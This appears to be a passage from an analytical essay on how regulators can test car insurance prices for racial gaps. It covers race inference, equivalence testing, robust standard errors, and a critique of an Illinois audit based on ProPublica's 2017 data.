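Labelling errors matter most when people disagree about whether territory is a legitimate factor. If it is not, the test counts price differences between places as part of the racial gap, and labels that rely on addresses can exaggerate that part. If it is, the regression compares people in the same place, where the labels depend mostly on names. Names identify Black Americans less reliably than Hispanic or Asian Americans, so labelling errors are likely to mix the groups and hide much of any remaining gap. Controlling for territory can therefore turn an overestimate of the gap into an underestimate, in addition to its intended effect of removing price differences between places.

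Regulators already face this uncertainty. The DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (2024) inferred drivers' race and found that Black drivers in Washington paid on average 1.46 times as much as white drivers. Blending alone would make this estimate too low, but errors tied to neighbourhood could make it too high.

### Estimating the gap without labels

An alternative method uses the probabilities as weights. Someone with an 80 percent chance of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black customer and 0.2 of a white one. Chen and colleagues showed that this gives the right price gap in a large sample if race is unrelated to price among people with the same name and address. If Black customers pay more than white customers with the same names and addresses, the estimate is too small.

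The two earlier examples show how much this condition matters. Suppose that in both, the method correctly gives the people it labelled Black an 80 percent chance of being Black, and everyone else a 5 percent chance.

| | Black customers pay $100 more everywhere | Price depends only on territory |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | $100 | $100 |
| Gap using labels | $75 | $133 |
| Gap using weights | $56 | $100 |

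Weights remove the error when the price gap comes from territory but increase it when the gap exists within each territory, for example because of credit scores. An insurer that prices on both territory and credit scores would probably underestimate the gap.

McCartan and colleagues developed a correction called BIRDiE, which instead assumes that surnames are unrelated to price among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. Suppose that in one neighbourhood, people with one surname pay $570 on average and 70 percent of them are Black, while people with another surname pay $520 on average and 20 percent of them are Black. If surnames are related to price only through race, the 50-point difference in the share of Black people accounts for the $50 difference in average price, so Black residents pay $100 more on average than white residents.

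This assumption suits insurance fairly well, since insurers rarely price on surnames. It is weaker for broad groups such as Asian Americans, whose surnames also reflect national origin and may be related to income. McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on party registration in North Carolina, where the true gap between Black and white voters in registering as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular existing method estimated the gap at 24.1 points, and BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5. They developed BIRDiE for categorical outcomes, so an analyst would have to sort premiums into bands or extend the method.

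Weights and BIRDiE both need calibrated probabilities, according to *ℓBISG* (2026), meaning that about 70 percent of people assigned a 70 percent chance of being Black must actually be Black. The probabilities may not be calibrated if an insurer's customers differ from the general population described by the census. Many studies also treat the probabilities as exact, which can make the margin of error for the gap look too small, according to *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024).

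Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that names and addresses generally can't determine the gap without strong assumptions. They therefore object to giving a single number, and their method finds every gap consistent with two datasets. One contains outcomes, names and addresses, and the other shows how race varies with name and address in the same population.

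Suppose 100 of the 200 people in the mostly Black territory pay a surcharge. Only 40 people there are white, so at least 60 of those who pay are Black. In the mostly white territory, 80 of the 800 people pay it, and they could include anywhere from none to all of the 40 Black residents. Between 30 and 70 percent of the insurer's Black customers therefore pay the surcharge. The share of white customers who pay falls from 15 to 5 percent as the Black share rises, so the gap is between 15 and 65 percentage points.

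A range this wide would not help a regulator calculate refunds, but it proves that a gap exists without any assumption about surnames. Using names as well as territories would usually narrow the range. To estimate an adjusted gap, the analyst would have to calculate the range among people with the same legitimate factors, and small groups would add uncertainty.

### Collecting or linking race data

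Asking customers for their race would avoid most of these problems if enough of them answered. The American Academy of Actuaries warns that some may refuse or give false answers because they fear their answers will affect their insurance. Insurers would also need to change their systems, some states would have to change their laws, and useful data would take years to build up. In the health insurers' records that Baeder and colleagues used, race was unknown or "other" for 45 percent of people. Refusal to answer can also be related to race, so the people who answer may not be representative. Even so, a voluntary sample could help an insurer check whether its inferred race probabilities are calibrated.

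A trusted third party could instead match insurance records to race data held elsewhere. The FTC (2007) did something similar for its study of credit scores, obtaining race and ethnicity data from the Social Security Administration because car insurers had none. Those records were also imperfect, because people who received a Social Security number before 1980 could describe themselves only as Black, white or other. The FTC used surnames to help identify Hispanic people in this group.

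Routinely having a third party match insurers' records to race data would require legal access to the data, funding and strict security, because matching uses names and other personal details. Insurers and the agency that holds the race data would also have to cooperate. The third party could run the regression itself and give the insurer only the adjusted gaps, so the insurer would never learn any customer's race.

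## Deciding whether an adjusted gap is too large

An estimated adjusted gap is almost never exactly zero, so a regulator needs a rule for deciding which gaps are too large. The rule has to account for both the size of the estimate and its uncertainty.

### Why a significance test is a poor pass mark

An insurer passes a significance test, such as the first step of Colorado's premium test, unless the data are strong evidence of a gap. The strength of that evidence depends on both the size of the gap and the number of customers.

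Suppose the average premium is $400 and the regulator accepts gaps of less than $20, or 5 percent of that average. Prices vary around the regression's predictions with a standard deviation of $150, and the two groups are the same size. The table gives the smallest estimated gap that would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Customers in each group | Standard error | Smallest significant gap |
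|---|---|---|
| 100 | $21.21 | $41.58 |
| 1,000 | $6.71 | $13.15 |
| 10,000 | $2.12 | $4.16 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.21 | $0.42 |

An insurer with 100 customers in each group could pass with a gap of $40, twice what the regulator accepts, while one with a million in each group would fail with a gap of only 50 cents.

### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance. The insurer passes only if the data are strong evidence that the gap is smaller. The method comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug acts much like the original. Failing to find a difference in a small trial would not be enough. Donald Schuirmann described the standard version, known as two one-sided tests, in 1987.

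Let Δ be the true adjusted gap and δ the tolerance. The starting assumption is |Δ| ≥ δ. The analyst tries to rule out a gap of +δ or more, and separately a gap of −δ or less, allowing a 5 percent chance of error each time. Both attempts succeed if the 90 percent confidence interval,

estimated gap ± 1.645 × standard error,

lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90 percent instead of the more familiar 95 because it leaves out 5 percent on each side.

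Huang and Hooker propose three verdicts. An insurer passes if the whole interval is inside the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval crosses the boundary, the verdict is "insufficient information". The next table applies these verdicts to four insurers, with a tolerance of $20.

| Insurer | Estimated gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Equivalence verdict |
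|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | $1 | $2 to $6 | Yes | Pass |
| B | $4 | $15 | −$21 to $29 | No | Insufficient information |
| C | $40 | $25 | −$1 to $81 | No | Insufficient information |
| D | $40 | $5 | $32 to $48 | Yes | Fail |

Insurer A would fail a significance test because of a $4 gap, while insurer C would pass despite an estimated gap of $40. Under the equivalence test, A passes and C needs to provide more data.

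More data helps an insurer whose prices are within the tolerance, because its interval gets narrower. With the same $150 standard deviation, an insurer with no true gap needs about 1,000 customers in each group for an 80 percent chance of passing. It needs about 2,800 if its true gap is $10 and about 11,000 if the gap is $15. The number keeps rising as the true gap approaches the tolerance, so an insurer just inside the tolerance may never have enough customers to pass.

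### Who has to prove what

A significance test requires the regulator to prove that an insurer's prices are unfair, while an equivalence test requires the insurer to prove that its gap is acceptable. Huang and Hooker compare these to "innocent until proven guilty" and "guilty until proven innocent". They favour putting the burden on insurers because insurers control the pricing system and hold most of the data. A significance test also gives insurers little reason to collect more data, since a small or noisy sample makes a gap harder to detect.

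This change is hardest on small insurers. With 100 customers in each group, the 90 percent interval in the example extends $35 either side of the estimate, so the insurer cannot pass a $20 tolerance whatever it charges. Penalising a company for being small would be harsh. In their conference paper, Huang and Hooker recommend that a failed test lead to an investigation instead of a penalty. A regulator could also let small companies combine several years of data.

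The paper is less clear about the middle verdict. Under its definition of conditional demographic parity, every result short of a pass is a violation, but its audit procedure also allows a verdict of insufficient information. The procedure is fairer to insurer B, whose estimated gap is only $4. But the middle verdict needs a consequence, such as a deadline for collecting more data. Otherwise an insurer could keep that verdict indefinitely, and the burden of proof would return to the regulator.

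Huang and Hooker also want the tolerance, the controls and the method of calculating standard errors fixed before anyone sees the results. An insurer that could choose among several sets of controls afterwards would have several chances to pass, so the 5 percent limit on the error rate would no longer hold.

### Standard errors for fixed prices

The conclusion also depends on calculating the standard error correctly. The usual calculation treats the difference between a price and the regression's prediction as random noise with the same spread for everyone. But a pricing formula determines each quote, so the difference comes from whatever the regression leaves out, and it can be much larger for some customers than for others.

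The remaining uncertainty concerns which customers or zip codes are in the sample. Huang and Hooker treat them as random draws from a larger population and ask how much the estimated gap would change with a different draw. They calculate this with a robust formula, often called a sandwich estimator:

(X′X)⁻¹ (Σ xᵢxᵢ′rᵢ²) (X′X)⁻¹.

Here xᵢ lists customer i's group and legitimate factors, X stacks these lists for all customers, and rᵢ is customer i's price minus the predicted price. The standard error of the adjusted gap is the square root of the diagonal entry for the group coefficient. The middle term uses each customer's own rᵢ, whereas the usual formula, σ²(X′X)⁻¹, uses one average spread, σ², for all customers.

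Suppose an analyst compares 104 mostly minority zip codes with 819 others and uses no controls. If prices have a standard deviation of $100 in the minority zip codes and $50 elsewhere, the robust standard error is

√(100²/104 + 50²/819) ≈ $10,

but the usual formula gives $6. If the two standard deviations are the other way round, the robust standard error is $6 and the usual formula gives $10. The spread in the smaller group matters more because its average rests on fewer prices.

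The same thing happened in Huang and Hooker's study of Illinois car insurers. The robust standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, and they differed by more than 15 percent at 14 of the 34 companies. Because the errors go in both directions, no simple safety margin would correct them. Robust standard errors are an easy remedy, as statisticians have used them since 1980 for ordinary data with uneven noise. Huang and Hooker use a version called HC3. Customers with unusual characteristics pull the regression toward themselves, which makes their differences look too small, so HC3 enlarges those differences.

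HC3 still treats every row of data as independent. Insurers often charge one rate across a territory of neighbouring zip codes, so 923 zip codes contain less information than 923 independent prices. The Illinois intervals are therefore probably too narrow. A regulator could arguably ignore sampling error if the insurer's test covers all its customers and the regulator cares only about what those customers paid. The regulator could then compare the gap directly with the tolerance, provided the data on race were reliable.

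### The Illinois audit

Huang and Hooker's audit, published in May 2026, covers liability insurance quotes from 34 companies in 923 Illinois zip codes. All the quotes are for the imaginary 30-year-old teacher described earlier, who also has excellent credit. At least half the residents are non-white in 104 of the zip codes. The audit controls for each zip code's average claims cost across all insurers and for whether the zip code is in Chicago.

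Claims costs were 11.6 percent higher in the mostly minority zip codes, but quotes there averaged $482, or 35.5 percent more than elsewhere. If quotes had been only 11.6 percent higher, they would have averaged about $397. After the adjustment, all 34 companies still charged more in the minority areas. The gaps ranged from $34 a year at Garrison Property and Casualty to $158 at Metropolitan Property and Casualty.

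All 34 companies failed the audit, but their results are not all independent. The companies belong to 15 insurance groups, and some sister companies, such as State Farm's two, have almost identical results.

A company passed only if the 90 percent interval for its price ratio lay between 0.80 and 1.25 and its dollar gap was less than $18.51, which is 5 percent of the average premium. The next table shows the three verdicts for the published intervals under each tolerance separately.

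| Largest acceptable surcharge | Pass | Insufficient information | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% ($18.51) | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| 10% | 0 | 3 | 31 |
| 15% | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| 20% | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| 25% (the 0.80 ratio) | 17 | 8 | 9 |

Every company fails because of the 5 percent margin. If the regulator used only the 0.80 ratio, half the companies would pass and about a quarter would fail. Geico Casualty, for example, charges 17 percent more in minority areas, which is well within the limit set by the 0.80 ratio but more than three times the 5 percent margin.

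The paper's text obscures this by saying that none of the intervals approaches the upper limit of the 0.80 band, when nine of the intervals in its table lie entirely above that limit and eight more cross it. The text also gives the significance level as 5 percent, while the table gives 10, but this makes no difference because both use 90 percent intervals.

The way the paper combines the two conditions is a more serious problem. As worded, the interval only has to fit within the wide 0.80 band, while the 5 percent margin applies to the estimate alone. A company with an estimated gap of 4 percent and an interval from −8 to +18 percent would pass, although its true gap could be three times the margin, which an equivalence test is supposed to rule out. Requiring the whole interval to fit within the 5 percent margin would fix this and make the 0.80 band unnecessary, because any interval that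 fits within the margin also fits within the band.

The choice of threshold also matters in Huang and Hooker's proxy test, described earlier. The test flagged none of the 34 companies with the usual standard errors and 16 with the corrected ones. (One passage in the paper gives the count as 17, but the table lists 16.) For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the correction raised the test statistic from 1.34 to 15.73, against a cutoff of 1.645.

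The count of 16 depends on the researchers' requirement that the coefficient on average claims cost change by more than 10 percent. With a 5 percent threshold, which their conference paper mentions as an example, the rule would flag all 34, and with a 15 percent threshold it would flag three.

The proxy test also adds little to the main result. Because every company quoted the same zip codes, the change in the coefficient is about 9 percent of the adjusted gap for each company, so a company with a larger gap shows a larger change. Average claims cost is a statewide figure that the researchers chose as a control, so a change in its coefficient doesn't show that an insurer used a proxy in its own formula.

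### The dispute over ProPublica's data

The Illinois data come from an investigation that ProPublica and Consumer Reports published in April 2017. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* compares two Chicago neighbourhoods. Insurers paid out $172 per car a year in mostly minority East Garfield Park and $216 in mostly white Lake View. Yet Geico Casualty quoted the standard driver $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View.

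ProPublica's reporters asked every state for claims data by zip code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied it. *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* explains that they fitted separate curves relating premiums to claims costs in minority and other zip codes, then compared the predicted premiums at similar costs. In Illinois, 33 of the 34 companies charged at least 10 percent more in minority areas. Huang and Hooker describe their audit as confirming this finding. It shows that a different statistical method gives a similar answer, but any flaw in the data affects both studies.

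The Insurance Information Institute objected within days. In *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, its chief actuary, Lynch (2017), argued that the reporters had compared one driver's premium with the claims of all drivers in a zip code. Suppose people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost $200 to insure and people who drive 5,000 cost $100, wherever they live. Everyone in one zip code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in a mostly minority zip code drives 5,000. An insurer that quotes a 10,000-mile driver $200 in both places treats the two places equally. But that quote equals the average claims cost in the first zip code and is twice the average in the second, so the reporters' comparison would make the insurer look discriminatory.

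This objection is sound in principle, and it applies to the 2026 audit too. Two zip codes can have the same average claims cost when one has dangerous roads and people who drive little, while the other has safe roads and people who drive a lot. But this would explain the Illinois gaps only if drivers in minority areas were cheaper to insure than drivers elsewhere who face the same local conditions. Lynch's example is hypothetical and doesn't show that they are.

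His point about policy limits may matter more. If a driver causes $60,000 of injuries, an insurer pays the full amount under a policy with a $100,000 limit but only $25,000 under one with a $25,000 limit. If people in minority areas buy lower limits, perhaps because they have less money, recorded claims there will understate the cost of the accidents. The standard driver's quote, though, is for $100,000 of injury cover per person in every area. California adjusted its claims data to a single level of cover, but the Illinois data was not adjusted.

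Lynch also objected that an insurer's own losses could differ from the state average, and that the reporters had not dealt with areas where insurers have little data. Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017) printed the two organisations' response, which said they had compared average premiums in minority areas with those in whiter areas that had similar accident costs. Their reply does not answer the main objection, because all the premiums were still for one kind of driver.

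They had repeated the analysis for more than 40 driver profiles, with similar results, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. When an insurer multiplies its rating factors together, switching to an older driver changes the price by the same percentage in both areas, so the ratio between the two prices stays the same.

The reporters' evidence on insurers' own losses was better. Nationwide had disclosed its losses by zip code in a 2015 California filing. When they used these in place of the state averages, the gap at its subsidiary Allied grew from 14 to 21 percent. But this is one company in one state, and ProPublica reported a correlation of only 0.43 between Nationwide's losses and the state's, while Huang and Hooker's conference paper gives it as 0.96. ProPublica argued that differences between individual insurers and the average were unlikely to produce higher prices in minority areas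 so consistently. That argument is reasonable if the differences are random, but lower policy limits in minority areas would affect every insurer's results in the same direction.

Four years later, *Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021) presented figures from the industry that avoid the single-driver problem. They appear to be loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims.

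| | Minority neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Rest of Illinois | 57.2% | 58.5% |
| Missouri | 66.0% | 62.6% |
| Texas | 70.2% | 66.0% |

If insurers overcharged minority areas relative to claims, the loss ratios there would be lower. They are lower only in Illinois outside Chicago, and only slightly. These figures may be compatible with the gaps in quotes, because people in minority areas may buy less cover, drive less or choose cheaper companies. Insurers could then collect a normal amount relative to claims there while quoting the standard driver a higher price. The loss ratios are also closer to a test of calibration than of conditional demographic parity, and they combine many insurers, so one company's overcharge might not be visible in the total.

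### What better controls could change

State regulators can see data that reporters cannot, and their reviews reached mixed conclusions. The Missouri Department of Insurance's *Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2018) found no systematic difference in price per unit of risk. Territories with higher rates tended to have higher loss ratios, the opposite of what overcharging would produce. It also found that territory multipliers were nearly twice as high in the areas with the largest minority populations as in those with the smallest, and concluded that any method based purely on geographic risk would separate customers by race to a significant extent.

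California's insurance department first called ProPublica's method flawed, then used it as the basis for a new way of reviewing rates. ProPublica's *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates* reports that the department made Nationwide and USAA correct their prices in September 2017. State rules let insurers with too little data on sparsely populated zip codes combine them with neighbouring ones, but both companies had applied the rules incorrectly. The department expected the corrections to remove most of the racial gap at both companies.

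Consumers Union (2017) asked the department to review past rates as well. The department declined, saying its staff had found no "valid legal issues". Its review also supported some insurers. In extracts that Lynch quoted, two unnamed companies each charged 25 percent more in poor minority areas, where losses were 40 percent higher for one company and 27 percent higher for the other.

These cases suggest that better data could clear some of the Illinois companies and strengthen the evidence against others. The most useful data would be each insurer's own claims costs by zip code, adjusted for policy limits and for the kinds of drivers it insures. More recent data would help too, because the audit compares quotes from 2017 with claims from 2012 to 2014.

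A regression usually adjusts too little for risk when risk is measured roughly. The published results imply that a 10 percent rise in average claims cost goes with only about a 1 to 3 percent rise in quotes. ProPublica took this weak relationship as a sign that prices have little to do with risk, but it would also arise if the state average were a poor measure of the risks insurers face. Even so, if quotes rose in proportion to the recorded claims costs, the average gap would still be about 21 percent. To close that gap, the claims data would have to show a larger difference between the two kinds of area.

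A control for population density might also reduce the gap. Only 49 of the 923 zip codes are in Chicago, so at least 55 of the 104 minority zip codes are elsewhere in Illinois. The audit compares them to mostly white zip codes across the rest of the state, many of which are probably rural. Within Chicago, ProPublica found gaps above 10 percent at only eight companies. Metropolitan Property and Casualty has the largest gap in the audit but charged 4 percent more in the city's risky minority areas.

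Since 1972, an Illinois law has required each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago, which may explain part of this pattern. Density is also a less likely explanation for companies such as Geico General, whose gap within the city was 19 percent.

Controlling for factors taken from the insurers' own formulas would not show whether an adjusted gap is too large. Huang and Hooker warn that territory multipliers they could not observe might explain the gaps. But every quote is for the same driver, so a company's quotes differ only by location, and controlling for its territory multipliers would reduce the adjusted gap to zero however it had set them. The regulator needs to know what drivers in each territory cost to insure, because the dispute is over whether the multipliers match those costs.

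With records of actual policies, a review would not have to rely on one imaginary driver. The District of Columbia's insurance department, DISB, obtained such records from insurers, so its review could measure what people paid better than the Illinois audit could. But the review relied on inferred race, and because DISB did not require insurers to describe their pricing models, it could not trace a gap to a particular part of a formula.

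### Where the tolerances come from

The 5 percent margin comes from Colorado's draft rule for life insurance. Huang and Hooker apply it to car insurance without arguing separately that it suits that market. A 5 percent difference in price also harms people quite differently from a difference of five percentage points in approval rates, which is Colorado's limit, so the shared number looks more like a convention than the result of a calculation.

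The 0.80 ratio comes from US employment law. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If a company hires 50 percent of white applicants, for example, hiring fewer than 40 percent of Black applicants would fall below that threshold. The rule is for choosing which cases to examine, and it usually compares unadjusted rates.

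There is little reason to apply the 0.80 threshold from hiring to adjusted prices. As a limit on surcharges, 0.80 becomes 1.25, which would let an insurer charge one group $93 a year more on a $370 premium after accounting for risk. An employer's hiring rates might differ by a fifth because of chance or unmeasured qualifications. Chance matters much less when a pricing formula is applied to thousands of customers, and a regulator can adjust for measured risk before applying the tolerance.

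Huang and Hooker acknowledge that neither tolerance is based on a welfare estimate of how much harm a gap does and what it would cost to prevent, which they leave to future research. Such an estimate would have to consider how many people pay the surcharge and how easily they can afford it. The $18.51 margin is small for one household, but it adds up to $18.5 million a year across a million drivers. It also rises with the amount of cover, to $75 for someone whose full policy costs $1,500. ProPublica found that car insurance quotes averaged 11 percent of household income in mostly minority zip codes and 5 percent in mostly white ones, so the same percentage surcharge takes a larger share of income in mostly minority areas.

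On the other hand, enforcing a tolerance costs money and can raise prices for other customers. A strict tolerance could also lead insurers to drop accurate rating factors that happen to widen the gap.

A tolerance also has to allow for measurement error. If missing controls could create a false gap of 10 percent, a 5 percent tolerance will fail insurers whose prices are fair. A confidence interval does not solve this because it covers only sampling error, and collecting more of the same data will not remove the false gap. Regulators could set a tolerance for the harm they are willing to accept and add a separate, published margin for measurement error, which they could reduce as insurers supply better data.
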